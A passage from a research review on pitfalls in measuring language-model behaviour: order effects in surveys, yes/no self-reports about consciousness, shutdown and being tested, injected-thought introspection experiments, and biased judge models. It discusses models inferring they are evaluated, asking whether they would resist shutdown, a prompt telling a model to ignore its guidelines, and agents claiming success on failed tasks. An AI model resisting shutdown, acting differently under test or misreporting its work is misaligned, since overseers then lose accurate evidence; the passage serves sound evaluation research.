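The answer letters also affected the results. On the Clinton–Gore pair, q was −0.56 with one assignment of letters and +0.92 with the other. The average, +0.18, looks like a moderate failure, but neither assignment gave a value close to it. Swapping the letters changed the pass/fail result for four of the 13 pairs.

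Kang also told the model to answer as an average American survey respondent from the year of the original poll. Seven of the eight pairs tested this way were still saturated, but some results changed completely. For one pair, q went from −0.01 to −1.00, so the answers never differed in one order and always differed in the other. The data could not show whether the model was repeating itself, reacting to a letter or doing something else. No pair clearly met a stricter criterion for quantum-like behavior, which requires q to exceed the two order effects combined.

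A single small model is little evidence about others, but saturation seems to be common. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 19 instruction-tuned models short yes/no questions. In about two thirds of cases, the model gave one answer a probability of at least 99% when given the question alone.

### One conversation or many

Armstrong's main experiment measured how a model's earlier answer affects its next one. It used 22 open models, including three base models, and 3,600 pairs of questions about the same subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong wrote either "Yes" or "No" into the conversation as the model's first answer and compared the model's responses to the second question.

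Armstrong avoided saturation by measuring the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". A fall from 99.9% to 99% is less than one percentage point but 2.3 units of log-odds. This scale reveals influences that would almost never change the model's answer. In ordinary probabilities, replacing "Yes" with "No" changed the probability of the second answer by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

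For most pairs of questions, an earlier "yes" made another "yes" more likely in all three base models but less likely in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models. The decrease need not be a bias, since someone who calls chess a sport may reasonably deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the content of the questions cannot fully explain the results. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model Kang tested, an earlier "yes" made another "yes" more likely in only 12% of pairs when the prompt described an opinion survey, but in 81% when it described a helpful assistant.

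Armstrong traced the effect to a pattern in each model's internal activations. Removing this one pattern eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model. But in two Qwen3 models, removing it also changed more than a third of the answers to questions asked alone, which suggests that the pattern contributes to a model's general tendency to say yes or no.

Armstrong inserted the first answers, so the experiment may not show how models react to answers they have chosen themselves. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, had seven models choose their own answers to a 120-item personality questionnaire, either with each item in a new conversation or with all the items in the same conversation. To see how stable the answers were, they ran each version three times, with the response options in a different order each time. The table shows the share of items that got the same score all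 three times.

| Model | New conversation for each item | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45% | 91% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 37% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54% | 67% |

Keeping the questions in one conversation made every model more consistent, and it usually did so for other changes of wording too. But when the researchers varied the instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 53% in separate conversations to 33% in a single conversation.

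Models also imitate their earlier answers, so the extra consistency does not show that a model has a stable personality. Sandhan and colleagues demonstrated this by falsifying the conversation so that the model seemed to have chosen the neutral option for every previous item. The models normally chose it for two or three of the 120 items. With the false history, the two GPT models chose it for 30 to 35, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it for all of them. The personality scores of Gemini and Llama also depended most on the order of the items, especially when items about the same trait came together.

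Studies of newer models also find that item order matters. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) used Gemini to simulate 1,141 people, each answering a 36-item questionnaire on media use in a single reply. To measure the ordinary variation between runs, the researchers first repeated the questionnaire unchanged, and up to 14% of the simulated people changed their answer to an item. When the items came in random order, up to 32% did. The panel still overestimated and underestimated the same kinds of media use with random ordering, and its average error fell slightly, from 16.8 to 14.8 points.

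It is harder to say whether models are more sensitive to question order than people. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) repeated an experiment on affordable housing in which participants considered sites near home and farther away. Changing which came first produced a statistically significant shift in the estimates from all four open models, but not in the estimate from people. The study did not directly test the difference between models and people, so the human effect may just have been too uncertain to detect.

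### The order of the answer options

People tend to choose options near the beginning of a list they read (primacy) and near the end of a list they hear (recency). One explanation is satisficing, in which a person settles for the first acceptable answer and so favors whichever option they consider first. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analyzed 548 experiments from Gallup's telephone surveys, all using questions with two options. Most of the effects were recency effects, and they were most common when the question or the options were hard to understand. On difficult questions, they were especially common among the least educated respondents.

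Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, found recency in language models, although models receive their options as text and people who read options tend to show primacy. They gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and asked each version of every question 25 times. All nine models chose an option more often when reversing the order moved it from first place to last. Llama 3.1 8B chose it more than 20 times as often. A later version of the study, which Kang describes, covered 18 models and found recency in almost all of them.

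The apparent recency bias may instead be a preference for high numbers. When Rupprecht and colleagues reversed a scale, they also renumbered it, so "Very important" went from first place with the number 1 to last place with the number 5. Either preference would produce the same result. Reversing the list while keeping each option's original number would distinguish them.

Other studies find different preferences. Columbia Business School describes an experiment in which AI systems judged which of two sets of items was more similar to a third. They chose the set listed first 63% of the time in 5,447 prompts and 64% in a simpler version with 64,800 trials. They also chose the label "B" over "C" 74% of the time. In Huang's moral dilemmas, by contrast, the position effect mostly favored the second option. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reversed and renumbered the options of a depression questionnaire.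 The scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama fell significantly, as they would if these models favored later or higher-numbered options, but Qwen's rose slightly. Researchers therefore cannot correct a model's results by assuming a particular position effect and subtracting it.

Averaging results over different orders is safer, but the average may contain little information. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gave 43 models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Many of the answers depended on the order and labels of the options, with a preference for the letter A. With the order randomized, the answers were spread almost evenly over the options. The models then seemed to represent whichever groups happened to have the most evenly spread answers. These were early models, but the problem applies to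 any model whose answers depend mostly on position.

### When to start a new conversation

Starting a new conversation for every item is better when a researcher wants to know how a model answers a question in isolation. It prevents earlier answers from acting as examples and makes the result independent of an arbitrary item order. It also gives the model fewer clues that it is taking a test. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues varied how many personality questions a model saw and found that models could infer that someone was evaluating them. The researcher still has to vary the order of the answer options, because a new conversation doesn't remove the effects of that order.

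Comparisons with people need more care, because survey respondents usually answer many questions in a row. If a model simulating Americans in 1997 sees only the Clinton question, its answers should be compared with the 50% from people who heard that question first. If the human data come from the middle of a long questionnaire, the model should probably see the preceding questions as well. Matching the percentages is also not enough, because a person's answers to different questions are related. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) criticizes earlier work for treating the answers as independent, and proposes also comparing the correlations between questions. When a model answers each question in a separate conversation, without a profile of the person it is simulating, nothing links one simulated person's answers to each other.

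Other evaluations are meant to measure how earlier answers influence later ones. An assistant answers a series of related questions, and an agent has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions. Testing these systems one question at a time would miss errors that spread from one answer to the next. The researcher should instead keep the questions in one conversation, try several orders, and repeat at least one order to measure how much the answers vary when the order stays the same.

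By asking the 1948 experiment's questions about reporters in separate conversations, a researcher could learn whether a model supports the same access for American and communist reporters by default. To learn whether a model that has just supported access for one side's reporters then supports it for the other's, the researcher would have to ask both questions in the same conversation.

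## Yes/no questions about a model's own states and intentions

A researcher who asks a model about reporters from two countries can compare the two answers. Researchers often ask a model about itself without a matching question. If they ask only "Are you conscious?", they have no answer key and no second answer to compare with the first.

"Yes" is also usually the more striking answer when a model is asked whether it is conscious, would resist shutdown or knows it is taking a test. Response bias can therefore cause false alarm if it favors "yes", or false reassurance if it favors "no".

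### Model-written statements

Researchers can get more test items by having a language model write them, as Ethan Perez and colleagues did in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Many of their tests, including those on conscious experience and shutdown, quoted a statement and asked the model whether it would say such a thing. In each set, "yes" indicated the tendency under study for about half the statements, and "no" indicated it for the rest.

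With balanced keying, a model that always says "yes" scores 50%, so it does not appear to claim consciousness or fear shutdown. But a model with no consistent view also scores 50%, and a strong lean toward either word moves the score of a model with a firm view toward 50%. The total score cannot distinguish these cases, so the researcher has to report separate scores for the items keyed "yes" and the items keyed "no".

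Balancing the questions also does not show why a model answers consistently. If training has taught a model to claim experiences, it will accept the claims, reject the denials and get a high score, whatever is happening inside it. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback claimed consciousness more strongly than models without that training. Several newer models mostly deny being conscious, and training could explain that too.

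### Asking about consciousness in several ways

Kaiser and Enderby asked their questions about consciousness, and the negated versions, about "you", language models in general, and humans. The human version is a useful control because its answer is hardly in dispute, and a model that answers "no" to everything would deny that people are conscious.

The table gives the average probability of a "yes" answer to the plain questions. The second row for each model shows the effect of a prompt that first directs the model's attention to its own processing.

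| Model and prompt | Humans | Language models | "You" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary | 96% | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, self-focused | 68% | 10% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ordinary | 96% | 18% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, self-focused | 62% | 34% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, ordinary | 87% | 5% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, self-focused | 85% | 4% | 16% |

With the ordinary prompt, all three models said that humans are conscious and denied being conscious themselves. In the detailed results for Qwen3-32B, the answers mostly reversed when the question was negated, so a lean toward "yes" or "no" does not explain them.

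The self-focused prompt resembles one from *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), which reported that such prompts lead models to claim experiences. The figures in the "you" column rise here too. But the same prompt made Qwen and Llama much less sure that humans are conscious, so part of the rise may be a general loss of certainty that moves every answer toward 50%. That cannot explain the whole rise, because Qwen's figure for itself rose by 26 points and its figure for language models by only 5. Kaiser and Enderby found that a few questions, such as whether the model can attend to its own mental states, accounted for most of the increase.

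A "yes" can also come from a misunderstanding. On questions about hearing, touch and other non-visual senses, GPT-OSS-20B gave "yes" a probability of 56% when asked about "you" but 4% when asked about "large language models". The models' written reasoning showed that they often took "you" to mean the user. The smallest Llama model gave only a 30% probability that humans are conscious. This suggests that it did not understand the questions, so its denials about itself mean little.

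Šekrst kept the subject the same and changed the instructions, running each prompt 25 times on a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters. When asked "Are you conscious?", the model affirmed that it was 2 times and denied it 23 times. When the prompt required one word and no hedging, it affirmed it 9 times and denied it 15 times. When the prompt included an instruction to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it affirmed it 19 times and denied it 6 times. The one-word instruction gives no hint about which answer to choose, yet it changed about a third of the answers. However, the model never agreed when the prompt stated that a researcher believed it had experiences, so it was not simply accepting whatever someone proposed.

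Šekrst also traced the denials to the example dialogues used to train the assistant, where the phrase "as an AI language model" appears roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens. Of the two large text collections used for earlier training, one doesn't contain the phrase and the other contains it 0.28 times per billion tokens. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained affirmation. The argument also applies to Kaiser and Enderby's results. Their reversed questions rule out a simple response bias, but a model can give consistent answers because it has learned a consistent policy. Kaiser and Enderby also looked for signs of lying in the models' activations and found no clear evidence, but they note that a truthful system can still be wrong about itself.

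### Shutdown and being tested

Questions about shutdown have the same weakness, and their opposites are harder to write. As with "approve" and "oppose", a model with no preference could sincerely answer "no" both when asked whether it would object to being shut down and when asked whether it would welcome it. Asking whether it is indifferent to shutdown could help, since a model with no preference should answer "yes". Even consistent answers only describe what the model says it would do. To learn what it does, the researcher would have to put it in a situation where it could resist shutdown.

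Questions about being tested are easier to check because the researcher knows the answer. The researcher needs to ask "Is this a test?" both during tests and in ordinary conversations with users, to separate the model's ability to tell them apart (sensitivity) from its tendency to say yes (the criterion). The question itself may make a test seem more likely, so the researcher should compare answers to the same wording in both settings and also ask "Is this an ordinary conversation?"

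### Injecting a thought

Šekrst argues that a self-report is evidence of what it describes only if "I" refers to the system that produces the report and the report depends on the state in question. Researchers can test for this dependence by changing a model's internal activations and asking the model whether it detects a change, but they cannot run the same test for consciousness because they cannot switch it on and off.

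In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether several Claude models could detect concepts injected into their activations. To get a vector for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, added the vector to its activations and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" Lindsey could check the model's answer, unlike an answer to a question about consciousness, because Lindsey knew whether the vector had been added.

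Claude Opus 4.1 noticed an injected vector and named its concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. These trials rule out a constant tendency to say "yes", but not a bias that the injection itself creates. If adding a vector makes a model say "yes" to every question, the model will say "yes" only in trials with an injection and will appear to detect injections perfectly.

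Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that Opus 4.1 normally answered with "no". The share of "yes" answers did not rise. The replies became incoherent at high strengths, but not at the strength used in the main experiment.

Lindsey also asked a vaguer question, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment. The injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but only two of the replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept. Opus 4.1 may have detected a disturbance without knowing what it was, or the injection may have made it more likely to say "yes" to a question whose answer was already uncertain. The unrelated questions don't help distinguish between these explanations if their answers were much more certain.

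### When confusion looks like detection

Victor Godet made this objection in *Introspection or confusion?*, after repeating a simplified version of the experiment on Mistral-Small (22 billion parameters) and on smaller Qwen and Llama models. As a control, Godet asked the models whether they believed that 1+1=3. Godet measured the gap between each model's scores for "Yes" and "No", which is the log-odds of "yes" when only those two answers count. As the injection grew stronger, the gap changed in much the same way for both questions.

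Godet's explanation is that a large disturbance pushes the gap toward zero on any question. A model that firmly answers "no" starts with a very negative gap, so confusion alone makes "yes" more likely. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" start at −5 for the injected-thought question and −10 for the arithmetic question. If an injection adds 6 to each, the probability of "yes" rises from below 1% on both questions to 73% on the first and 2% on the second. A researcher who counts answers would see a large effect on the first question and almost none on the second, although the injection changed the log-odds equally. Godet therefore asked researchers to report the continuous gap for control questions, across many layers and injection strengths.

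Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it detected an injected thought. Under the same injections, they also asked it questions with an obvious "no" answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of injection layer and strength, the shifts toward "yes" on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999. The average difference between the shifts was −0.006 on the log-odds scale, with a reported uncertainty of 0.033. A "yes" to the injected-thought question is therefore no evidence that this model detected the injection.

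An appendix to the paper conflicts with the main text, concluding that the model's "yes" answers reflect genuine detection. It gives the same two figures for a different control question and a different set of layers and strengths, but there −0.006 is the shift on the control question itself. The main text has better support, because all 40 of its results lie on the line of equal shifts and Godet found a similar pattern in other small models.

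*Introspection or entropy?* turns the comparison into a score. If Δ is the change that an injection causes in a model's preference for "yes" over "no", the score is:

S = Δ(injected-thought question) − Δ(factual question)

A positive score shows a specific effect on the report about injection only if confusion would move the gaps for both questions by the same amount. Suppose an injection halves every gap. The injected-thought question goes from −5 to −2.5, a shift of 2.5. A factual question that starts at −10 shifts by 5, so S is 2.5 − 5 = −2.5. One that starts at −2 shifts by 1, so S is 2.5 − 1 = +1.5. The score can therefore have either sign without any introspection, depending on how certain the model was about the control question.

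### Easy controls and difficult ones

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested controls with different degrees of certainty on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They added the concept vector only while the model processed an earlier exchange, then removed it before asking about an injection, so the model had to rely on what it had stored from that exchange. In an online reply to the noise objection, Vogel argued that this design greatly reduces the noise in the answer.

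With a plain prompt, the injection hardly mattered, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might introspect, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%, a shift of 39.1 percentage points. The researchers compared this with four kinds of control question:

- Sixteen questions with a clear "no" and eight with a clear "yes" shifted by less than 0.2 points.
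- Six questions with no settled answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, shifted by up to 8.0 points.
- Four questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points.

The eight questions whose correct answer is clearly "yes" help separate confusion from a pull toward "yes", because only confusion should lower their "yes" rate. However, the model may be too certain of these answers for either effect to show. The misconception questions show that an injection can considerably change answers to unrelated questions when the model is unsure. In several prompt conditions, answers to these questions shifted more than answers to the question about injection. The largest shift was still on the injection question, but four misconception questions are too few to show how large a shift uncertainty alone can cause.

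Neither a constant bias toward "yes" nor reliable detection explains all the results. When the prompt contained a poetic text, the model had a 47% probability of answering "yes" without an injection, and injecting a concept lowered that probability. One of the best prompts, with 84% accuracy, combined a vague question with meaningless filler text. The prompt clearly affects whether the model reports an injection, but not always by giving the model relevant information.

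Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested whether the plausibility of control questions in the setting also matters. They used two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Injections had little effect on answers to short unrelated questions. Among the questions that Qwen normally answered with "no", only one, about whether it had a special interest in fruits, exceeded 3% "yes".

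Some of the other controls used the same story as the main experiment, in which a researcher acts on half of the trials and the model has to say whether the current trial is one of them. The table compares Qwen's answers during injections. The rows for the short questions cover all the tested layers and strengths, while the other rows cover those at which Qwen often reported injected thoughts.

| Question | "Yes" during injections |
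|---|---|
| Short unrelated questions, except the one about fruits | Below 3% |
| Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind? | 12–16% at the most affected layer |
| Do you have hands you can feel right now? | Up to 29% |
| Do you detect an injected thought? | 30–60% |

Without an injection, Qwen always answered "no" to the absurd question about the cow. With both the injection and the story, it answered "yes" in up to 16% of its coherent replies. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the higher rate for the question about injected thoughts shows some real detection. That is plausible, but subtracting 16% from 30% or 60% doesn't measure how much, for the reason Godet gives. If "yes" to the cow question was much less likely at the start, raising it to 16% may have required as large a shift as raising "yes" to the injected-thought question to 60%.

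Lederman and Mahowald also showed the models a transcript of another model in the same experiment and asked whether that model had received an injection. At many layers, the models said "yes" as often as they did about themselves, although they had no evidence about the other model. Lederman and Mahowald attribute this to a bias toward "yes" specific to this kind of prompt, so they concentrated on layers where the models rarely said "yes" about the other model. In an earlier version of the paper, they took the difference between the two conditions at those layers as evidence of direct access to internal states. They later found that long prompts about the model itself also lowered detection, and now suspect that prompt length caused much of the difference.

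### What a control question has to match

A good control question has the same default answer as the question under study. If a model normally denies an injected thought, the control should also normally get a "no", so that a shift toward "yes" can affect both answers. The model should also be about equally uncertain on both questions, since a default "no" can have a probability of 95% or 99.999%. A researcher can check this from the log-odds before any injection. Finally, "yes" should be about equally plausible in the setting. Asking whether the Moon is made of green cheese fails this requirement when the researcher has just told the model in the main prompt that an injection happens half the time.

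The better a control meets these requirements, the harder it is to interpret. A question about unusual sensations is uncertain, plausible and close in subject to the injected-thought question, but an injection does make the model's state unusual, so a "yes" may be partly correct. The researcher needs a question that resembles the main one except that the injection gives no reason to say "yes". The question about another model comes close, although its prompt was much longer.

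Reversing the question can rule out a preference for "yes", but not confusion. Suppose the prompt asks "Is your processing free of injected thoughts?" A model that detects an injection should change its answer from "yes" to "no", while a bias toward "yes" should keep the answer at "yes". But confusion would also lower the probability of a confident "yes" toward 50%, so the researcher still needs matched controls in both directions.

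*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* suggests naming a concept in the prompt that differs from the injected one. For example, the model would read that the researcher injects thoughts about oceans on some trials, while the injected vector represents bread. A model that reports an injection only because the concept named in the prompt seems prominent should then tend to answer "no". A model that notices injections of any concept could still answer "yes", as long as the question covers injected thoughts in general.

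A model's rate of false reports can change with the wording of the question, so researchers have to measure it again for each wording. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B, which takes images as well as text, reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one. With a reworded prompt, and still with nothing injected, it reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects, giving associations such as "temptation" for an apple.

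### Evidence beyond the word "yes"

A bias toward "yes" would not enable a model to name the concept that someone injected. Under its standard prompt, Gemma detected the injection in 44.7% of trials, and in 34.7% it also named the concept without claiming to see it in the image. None of its answers to 100 unrelated factual questions changed from "no" to "yes". With a prompt to give the first word that came to mind, the same injection produced the exact concept word 3.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% in the injection task. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tested five other models. Four named the concept less often in the injection task than with the first-word prompt, and the fifth could not follow that prompt.

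*Introspection or entropy?* points out that after a model writes that it detects an injected thought, it naturally goes on to name one, while the vector is still making the concept's name more likely. Lederman and Mahowald tested this in Qwen by stopping the injection before the model began its reply. The detection rate hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. The model thus seems able to detect a disturbance without knowing its content, and much of its success in naming probably comes from the vector still influencing its words as it replies.

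A forced-choice question can be answered without saying "yes" or naming the concept. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of five sentences and asked which one it was. Llama 3.1 8B, whose "yes" answers had been uninformative, chose correctly about 88% of the time at its best layer and strength, where guessing would give 20%. Its average accuracy over all settings was much lower, at 17% in a version with ten sentences, where guessing would give 10%. *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's* cites a similar experiment in which Gemma 3 27B reached 98% at one layer. Uninformative answers to a yes/no question therefore do not show that a model lacks access to the injection. A correct choice does not prove introspection either, because the injection might draw the model's attention to that sentence and make its number a more likely answer, without the model representing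 anything about its own state.

Even a model that accurately detects an injected thought may be detecting something broader than the injection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) told models in the prompt that they were obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything into their activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. Even with a separate answer option for manipulation through the prompt, they could not reliably distinguish the two. Their "yes" could mean that they detected something unusual, which is more informative than a general bias toward "yes" but less specific than the question implies.

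Macar and colleagues also studied how the answer arises inside a model, Gemma 3 27B, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They took pairs of concept vectors that the model detected well and injected the difference between them in each direction. For 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection in both directions. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction in the activations, reversing the difference should have pushed the model toward "no". Confusion caused by any disturbance could also produce reports in both directions, but this happened for only 3.2% of pairs of poorly detected concepts, so the response depends on more than the presence of a disturbance.

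In the same experiments, training changed how readily the model said "yes". Before assistant training, Gemma reported an injected thought about 42% of the time whether or not there was one. The finished assistant made no false reports but reported only 10.8% of real injections. When the researchers removed an internal pattern associated with refusing requests, it reported 63.8% of injections, and false reports rose to 7.3%. Part of this change may be a lower threshold for saying "yes", but the gap between true and false reports also widened, so the trained reluctance had kept the model from reporting some injections it could detect. A researcher could remove the same pattern before asking the model whether it is conscious, but there are no known cases to compare against, so a change from "no" to "yes" would not show which answer was right.

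## Judge models and activation probes that return yes or no

Researchers also use yes/no verdicts as measurements. Judge models give these verdicts on other models' outputs. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, labels a statement true or false. Researchers can measure the bias of a judge or a probe by testing it on items whose correct label they know.

### How often judges accept bad outputs

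Most of the 14 judges in *Beyond Consensus* rarely caught invalid feedback on student programs, but this hardly lowered their accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. On such a set, a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback is right 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepts everything, which is right 92.5% of the time.

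The study's term for the judges' leniency is "agreeableness bias." By the formulas for d' and c, the judge in this example has a sensitivity of about 1.08 and a criterion of −1.21, so it can partly tell valid from invalid feedback but accepts far too readily. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its calculated sensitivity is 1.07, so it was stricter than the judge in the example but no better at telling valid from invalid feedback.

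Voting helped little, because more than a quarter of the invalid items were accepted by all 14 judges. A majority vote caught 19.2% of invalid items. Rejecting an item whenever four judges marked it invalid caught 30.9%, while still letting through 95.5% of valid items.

Newer judge models do better on some tasks. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 models decide whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer or phone, using 1,019 human-labeled recordings of attempts, including a subset of the 284 hardest. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge model's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with human verdicts.

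| Judge and task | Valid outputs accepted | Invalid outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Most judges, feedback on programs | Over 96% | Under 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, feedback on programs | 83.8% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, agent tasks | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, agent tasks | 80.9% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, agent tasks | 99.8% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, hardest agent tasks | 69.8% | 69.7% |
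| Qwen3-VL-30B, hardest agent tasks | 98.8% | 1.5% |
| Judge of legal answers | 85.0% | 96.8% |

Across the 27 judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. A general preference for accepting attempts explains only part of this. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions from the record changed 22.7% of verdicts. Altering the screenshots changed 5–7%, no more than repeating the same judgment with random sampling. Sun and colleagues infer that judges rely on the agent's own account, so they tend to accept a failed attempt that ends with a claim of success. The account was also useful evidence, since accuracy fell by 7.2 points without it.

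The legal judge was too strict. It sometimes failed answers that were correct but left out detail, which the human raters accepted.

Some studies report leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances. In *SLMJury* (2026), this share was 60–65% for the three best small judges. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten judges the correct answer alongside each response. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, but the share of errors that were wrong acceptances differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models. It fell by 28.9 points with a more detailed prompt.

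That measure depends on the base rate. Suppose a judge gets 10% of valid outputs and 10% of invalid outputs wrong, so it has no bias toward either answer. If 80% of the outputs are invalid, 80% of its errors will be wrong acceptances. The measure is also imprecise for accurate judges. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors on the study's 600 items, so a few verdicts can change the share considerably. Reporting the two rates in the table separately avoids both problems.

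### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A researcher who knows both rates can correct a judge's overall pass rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for judge models.

Let T be the true share of valid outputs and O the share that the judge passes. In this literature, sensitivity (Se) means the share of valid outputs that the judge passes, which is the hit rate rather than d'. Specificity (Sp) is the share of invalid outputs that it fails. The judge passes some valid outputs and some invalid ones:

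O = T × Se + (1 − T)(1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain T gives O = T(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and solving for T gives the correction:

T = (O + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 passes 90% of a model's outputs, the corrected rate of valid outputs is (0.90 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.21, or about 71%. This matches the observed pass rate, since the judge passes 96% of the 71.4% that are valid and 75% of the 28.6% that are invalid, which adds up to 90%.

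Lee and colleagues show that a judge's raw pass rate overstates the true rate when the true rate is below (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), where Se is the judge's sensitivity and Sp is its specificity, and understates it when the true rate is above that threshold. For this judge, the threshold is about 95%, so the raw pass rate is too high for any model whose true rate is lower than that.

### When the correction becomes unstable

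The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is Youden's J, the difference between the judge's pass rates for valid and invalid outputs. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes both kinds of output equally often, since that judge's verdicts give no information about validity.

When J is small, the correction magnifies errors in the inputs. In the example, J is 0.21, so an error of one point in the observed pass rate becomes almost five points in the corrected one. The corrected rate would be 62.5% if the specificity were 0.20 instead of 0.25, and 77% if it were 0.30.

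Researchers estimate Se and Sp by having people label a calibration set, which adds uncertainty. With n test items, m₁ valid calibration items and m₀ invalid ones, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as:

[O(1 − O)/n + (1 − T)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + T² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

With 100 calibration items of each kind and an unlimited test set, the margin of error in the example is about 17 percentage points either way, so the judge's 90% is compatible with a true rate from 54% to 89%.

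This judge should pass between 75% and 96% of outputs, which gives a corrected rate between 0 and 1. Outside that range, the formula gives impossible rates, below 0 or above 1. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labeled examples for estimating specificity on a film catalog, and three of its four corrected rates there were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations with a transaction agent where people confirmed 23. With an observed rate of zero, the correction cannot give a positive estimate.

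The correction works better with an accurate judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, so J was 0.84. At that value, the correction increases a one-point error in the observed rate to only 1.2 points. The researchers had to assume that these rates also held for the other pairs, 65,704 in total.

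### Why error rates may not transfer

The correction still holds if only the share of valid outputs changes, because sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) each describe just one kind of output, valid or invalid. But these rates can change if the new outputs are harder to judge or contain different mistakes.

The error can be large on the agent tasks. In the hardest cases, about 30% of attempts succeeded, but Claude Opus 4.8's rates imply that, as a judge, it passed about 42%. Correcting that figure with its rates from the full set lowers it only to 39%. The same correction lowers Qwen3-VL-30B's pass rate from about 99% to 97%.

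A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it evaluates. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions. Its J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, and nothing in the result indicated the error.

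Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler also tried PPI++, which starts from the model's accuracy on the human-labeled sample and adjusts it for the difference between the judge's pass rates on that sample and on the test set. The adjustment shrinks when the judge is poor, so a small J does not magnify errors. PPI++ put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but its interval excluded the true difference.

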